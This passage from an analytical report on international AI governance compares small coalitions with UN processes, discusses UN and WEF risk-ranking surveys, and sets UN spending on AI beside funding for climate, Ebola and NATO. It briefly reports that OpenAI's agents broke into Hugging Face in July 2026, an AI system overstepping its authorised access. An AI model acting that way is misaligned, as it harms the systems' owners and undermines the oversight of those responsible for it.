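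The United States prefers to deal directly with its own companies. In September 2026 Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where they agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the code as mainly self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

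The American code is therefore firmer than the Paris Call because it has dates and covers two of the largest companies that stayed out of the Call. But other governments have no say in the standards, although their citizens use the same models. A future president could also abandon the arrangement as easily as Trump abandoned much of his predecessor's AI policy.

Governments and companies can join more than one camp. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO as a potential leading institution in July and signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the American code. For a middle-sized country, joining every group makes sense as a way to get training from China and safety information from Europe. It is also easy, because no group has yet asked its members for anything that would conflict with membership of another.

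### Speed and exclusion

Supporters of small groups argue that a few willing governments can act while the UN is still negotiating. Norway and Finland published their appeal about two months after the July break-in, and seven weeks later France had got companies to sign a declaration. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway also agreed on 12 November to work more closely on AI security, defence and international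 governance.

So far, though, this speed has mostly produced declarations. The best evidence of faster action comes from the earlier summits. Bletchley Park led to the safety institutes, and Seoul to the companies' published risk policies, each within months. The UN was not so much slower when it had a clear task. Its scientific panel issued its first report less than two years after the panel was promised. Small groups can also lose momentum, as when the third REAIM summit on military AI attracted far fewer signatures than the second.

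The case against small groups is that they leave out most countries exposed to frontier AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Even with 18 signatories, the Paris Call represents fewer than one in ten UN members. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have called for a more inclusive dialogue in which the UN plays an essential role. They also want AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects. A small group of rich countries may easily leave these out, as Britain did with bias.

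Exclusion matters more for some tasks than for others. Barbados loses little if British and Japanese scientists agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, provided they publish the method. It loses more if the same group decides who is warned about a flaw in banking software, because a country outside the alert system may learn of the flaw only when attackers use it. It has the most reason to object to being left out of decisions about who pays for damage, because countries that export AI and countries that buy it have conflicting interests on that question.

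The small groups also leave out the governments with the most power over frontier AI. Neither China nor the United States has signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, which partly makes up for this because a company can install a shutdown mechanism without waiting for its government. That does not help with Chinese developers, Google or Meta. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the principles could reach them, because few companies would give up Europe and Japan. Mottley wants similar leverage for buyers, but a company could do without Barbados, whose population is under 300,000. A small state would need to set such conditions jointly with larger ones, which would have to include it in the drafting.

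## Risk rankings and money: where AI stands beside climate and other risks

At Bridgetown, governments asked for protection from AI and for money to use it. Both requests compete for funding with older concerns, including climate change, epidemics and war. Two surveys of officials and experts give some idea of how seriously influential people take AI compared with these other dangers. UN budget documents record what member states have been asked to pay.

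### The UN survey

Between February and May 2024, the UN ran an online survey on 28 global risks for its first *Global Risk Report*. The United Nations (2024) used 1,111 of the 1,786 responses; most of the others were too incomplete. Respondents from 136 countries rated from 1 to 7 how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score.

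| Risk | Rank out of 28 | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 |
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | 14 | 31.7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 |

The ranks exaggerate the differences between risks. AI is seven places below war but only 1.6 points behind it. Twelve risks in the middle of the list are within 2.4 points of one another. Climate change has a much clearer lead over AI.

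AI's ranking also depends on how the UN divided up the risks. The UN listed disinformation, cybersecurity and the concentration of power in technology companies separately, although AI contributes to all three. Its definition of the AI risk mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, but not the loss of human control that Yoshua Bengio described to the Security Council.

Forty-two per cent of respondents expected AI risks to seriously affect much of humanity between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period and just ahead of a new pandemic at 41 per cent. Respondents also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. Climate change received the highest average, 4.8 out of 7, and AI received 4.1. The UN therefore included AI among eleven "global vulnerabilities", important risks that institutions are poorly prepared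 for, but left out climate inaction and large-scale war. A diplomat could fairly cite the survey to argue either that climate change matters most or that AI most needs new institutions.

Only 83 respondents answered on behalf of a member state. Another 436 were risk experts or academics and 387 came from civil society groups, so the UN survey is weak evidence of what governments would vote for. Almost half of all respondents were from Europe or North America, where AI did not make the top ten. AI did make the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, but those regions had only 90 and 71 respondents.

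### Two years and ten years in the Davos survey

Ministers and UN officials often quote the risk rankings of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, although it is not an intergovernmental body. For the latest ranking, the Forum used 1,302 of the responses it collected from its network of experts and decision-makers between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It asked respondents to pick the one risk out of 33 that was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and to rate the severity of every risk from 1 to 7 over the next two years and the next ten.

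The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives AI a very different place on each question.

| Risk | Likeliest crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss | Outside the top ten | 26 | 2 |
| Armed conflict between or within states | 2 | 5 | Outside the top ten |
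| Infectious diseases | Outside the top ten | 27 | Outside the top ten |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |

AI ranked eighth among the most likely crises of 2026 but only thirtieth for severity over two years, partly because the two rankings are calculated differently. Respondents could name just one risk for 2026, and most chose conflict, trade wars or another familiar danger. Only 4 per cent, or about 50 people, chose AI, which was enough for eighth place. The severity ranking averages everybody's ratings, so a worried minority affects it much less. The Forum explains the low two-year rank by saying that respondents either considered AI's dangers distant or counted them under other risks, such as war and disinformation.

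The World Economic Forum points out that AI climbs 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk, but biodiversity loss climbs 24. Respondents generally ranked slow or developing dangers higher on the ten-year list and trade disputes lower, so AI's climb is not evidence of special alarm about AI. Still, a minister planning for the next election and one planning for 2036 could draw opposite conclusions from the same survey.

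The UN and World Economic Forum rankings should not be read together as a trend, because the UN asked about likelihood as well as severity, looked ahead to 2050 and used a different list of risks. AI came 17th in the UN's survey in early 2024 and fifth in the ten-year list from the Forum's 2025 survey. The Forum's own rankings over time are a better guide, and they show long-term concern rising gradually. In 2022 "adverse tech advances" came eighth over ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). AI later became a separate entry, and came sixth in the 2025 edition and fifth in the 2026 edition. The Forum's respondents also changed between editions, and the 2025 edition used only 909 responses.

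Perception surveys show which dangers worry officials and experts at a particular time, and those worries can influence what they fund. The surveys cannot measure the danger itself. An economist's guess about pandemics counts as much as an epidemiologist's, and both surveys closed long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They also do not represent the public. By contrast, interviewers for the World Risk Poll, which surveys ordinary people, spoke to 143,459 people in 2025, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* (2026).

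### What the UN spends on AI

Member states gave the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue no new money. In the resolution that created them, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources". It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, four existing offices share the secretariat work for the Dialogue: the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies, its technology office and the Secretary-General's staff.

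Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, have supported the Panel. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the Panel for naming these donors without stating how much they gave, in what form or on what conditions. It found no evidence that the donors had influenced the Panel's findings. But outsiders cannot fully judge the Panel's independence without those details, and that independence was the main argument for keeping governments at a distance.

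In late 2024 Guterres asked for $2.69 million to run a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025, and estimated $3.44 million for 2026. The money would pay for ten new posts and six that donors had been funding. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a group of experts that reviews UN spending plans before the General Assembly decides, supported the six existing posts but advised against all ten new ones. It wanted a clearer account of what the office would do that other UN bodies did not, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024).

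Until then the UN's technology envoy had depended on gifts, which totaled $5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave $1.79 million. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave $1.5 million, more than twice as much as Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom combined.

The sums for military AI are even smaller. Guterres's 2025 report on the subject required $143,800, all to process a document of about 50,000 words and issue it in six languages, according to the UN General Assembly. The United Nations put the cost of five projects from the First Committee's 2024 session, including this report, at nearly $800,000 for 2025. The others included work on verifying nuclear disarmament, a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war and support for the working group on ICT security. That group, the predecessor of the Global Mechanism, wanted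 up to ten extra days of meetings, according to the United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.13*.

UN counter-terrorism work has attracted much larger gifts than the technology envoy has. In 2014, the year Islamic State seized Mosul, Saudi Arabia gave $100 million to the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, about 19 times what the envoy received from all donors in almost four years. The regular budget, to which every member state must contribute, pays for the Security Council's own counter-terrorism staff.

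The General Assembly then cut the UN's regular budget by about 7 per cent, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, and abolished some 2,900 posts. The Panel and the Dialogue had no allocation of their own to cut, but they depend on staff from offices under pressure to save money. UNESCO, the cultural agency that helps run the Dialogue, has a separate budget, but the United States, which had been paying about 8 per cent of it, is due to leave the agency at the end of December 2026. UN bodies already compete for digital mandates, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so an office may now have a financial reason to present its work as AI work.

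### A fund for AI in developing countries

In 2024, Guterres's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund for AI. In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked him for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. He responded in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The options would not require any government to pay. Their aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

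Funding for the preparations was also limited. The UN had asked for $24,500 to issue this report in its six official languages, but the budget committee advised it to cover this from existing resources. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, lists the task as completed because Guterres submitted the report.

He later estimated that the fund would need $3 billion. No government appears to have publicly pledged anything to it by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a large commitment is a private pledge of US$1 billion that the Gates Foundation made in September 2026 to improve access to AI, as AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reports. The foundation will decide how to spend that money, whereas developing countries would expect a say in how a UN fund spends its money.

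### Ebola, climate and NATO

The sums in the table below are not adjusted for inflation and cover different periods, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

| Purpose | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| UN report on military AI, 2025 | $143,800 | Request to the UN regular budget |
| UN technology envoy, 2021 to 2024 | $5.3 million | Voluntary gifts |
| UN Ebola mission, September to December 2014 | $49.9 million | Spending limit under the UN regular budget |
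| Fund for climate loss and damage, to mid-2025 | About $770 million | Voluntary pledges by governments |
| NATO Innovation Fund, over 15 years | €1 billion | Investment by 24 NATO members |
| Proposed AI capacity fund | $3 billion | No known government pledge |
| Green Climate Fund, 2024 to 2027 | About $12.8 billion | Voluntary pledges by governments |

The General Assembly approved money for the Ebola mission within weeks of the Security Council finding that the outbreak threatened the peace. The mission was a small part of the total response. The UN had appealed for almost $1 billion for the first six months, and in December 2014 the US Congress approved about $5.4 billion for fighting Ebola at home and abroad.

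The Climate Security Mechanism has ten field advisers and relies largely on donors. The Green Climate Fund, by contrast, is a large international financier that pays for projects to cut emissions and adapt to warming in developing countries. Its latest funding round includes $3 billion that the Biden administration pledged but the United States never paid. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled that pledge and another $1 billion left over from an earlier round.

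NATO's fund is the clearest case of new money going to technology for defence purposes. NATO members agreed to create it in 2021, and it began operating in 2023. It buys shares in young companies that work on AI, robotics, quantum technology and other fields with both civilian and military uses. Its first investments included ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles, and Fractile, a British designer of AI chips. The United States, France and Canada did not join the fund. Unlike a grant to a ministry in Sierra Leone, the fund is an investment on which its members hope to earn a return. Its €1 billion is spread over 15 years, which is less than €70 million a year.

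### Whether threat language attracts money

Barry Buzan's claim that national security mobilises resources fits the funding for Ebola, counter-terrorism and NATO, but not the largest sum in the table, which is for the Green Climate Fund. Governments created the fund in 2010, without the Security Council's involvement, under the climate convention, in which rich countries had accepted a duty to help poorer ones pay for climate action.

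AI does not fit this pattern well either. Since 2023 speakers have told the Council that AI could threaten humanity, but member states still asked the Panel to manage with existing resources. Britain, by contrast, provided an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, almost two years before it put the word "security" in the institute's name.

The budget for the Pact for the Future allows a rough comparison of security and digital work, because the same committee considered both in one report. Guterres wanted 22 posts for mediation and conflict prevention, which UN officials justified by citing states' concern about "increasing and diverse threats to international peace and security". The committee advised against at least 12 of them. It also advised against all ten new posts for the technology office, whose work the officials described mainly in terms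 of cooperation and development. In both cases the committee mostly argued that the UN already had staff who could do the work or should wait for a review, so its members seem to have cared more about duplication than about threats.

The broader comparisons cannot prove that threat language causes spending, because a frightening event tends to produce both. Congress approved its Ebola money two months after a patient died of the disease in Texas, and might well have done so without a Council resolution. Saudi Arabia made its gift while Islamic State was advancing near its border. NATO's members already had defence budgets, a shared adversary and an institution to manage the money.

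The purposes differ too. A few dozen scientists can review research on AI for a tiny fraction of the cost of sea walls, so the Panel's small budget does not by itself show that states think AI is unimportant. The missing pledges to the AI capacity fund are better evidence of low priority, because computing power and training are expensive and developing countries have repeatedly asked for them. According to the United Nations, the Group of 77 and China still called capacity-building a core priority when they accepted the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. But the fund has mostly been presented as a development project, so defence ministries have little reason to pay for it, and aid ministries have less to give.

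### Whether AI displaces climate and development

Attention to AI could harm other causes by taking donors' money, officials' time or space on the agenda. The Forum's survey is some evidence that climate is losing attention. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, critical change to the Earth's systems fell seven places in the two-year ranking and biodiversity loss fell five. A fall in rank may only mean that other risks rose, but environmental risks also received lower severity scores, according to Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

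AI probably did not cause that decline, because it stayed near the bottom of the two-year list. Recession, inflation and economic confrontation between states rose most, by eight places each. AI and environmental risks both rank high on the ten-year list.

In the UN's budget, AI competes with climate and other risks mainly for staff time. For the military AI report, Guterres told the General Assembly that he could not identify any activity to stop or postpone, so he asked for additional money instead of displacing other work. The Panel and the Dialogue, however, are to be supported "within existing resources", so staff who organise meetings on AI have less time for other work. Given the size of the secretariat, the loss to climate or development must be small.

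The larger sums also suggest that AI has not yet taken much money from climate or development. In the United Nations' *Sevilla Commitment* (2025), governments estimated the gap in development financing at $4 trillion a year. Even a fully funded AI capacity fund would equal less than a thousandth of one year's gap. The United States cancelled its $4 billion in climate pledges because the Trump administration opposed international climate policy, not to give the money to AI.

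There is better evidence that defence spending as a whole displaces aid. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for higher military spending. The reason was Russia rather than AI, but governments might also move money from aid to defence if they came to treat AI mainly as a military contest.

Many developing countries do not accept that AI competes with development. A farmer's weather forecast or a clinic's diagnostic tool may depend on AI. Guterres warned in July 2026 that AI could widen inequality between countries unless they cooperated, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). But a health ministry that buys an AI system may have to employ fewer nurses, and a donor may relabel an existing project as AI without adding any money. It is also unclear whether the Gates Foundation's billion adds to its spending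 on vaccines and AIDS treatment or replaces some of it.

Jeremy Shiffman could show that AIDS funding had probably displaced other health aid because he had 14 years of donor spending to compare. A similar study of AI would have to track aid for health, climate and digital projects country by country, and separate new money from money for existing projects that had been renamed. Governments have discussed AI as a general subject at the UN for only about three years, which is too short for such a study to find much.
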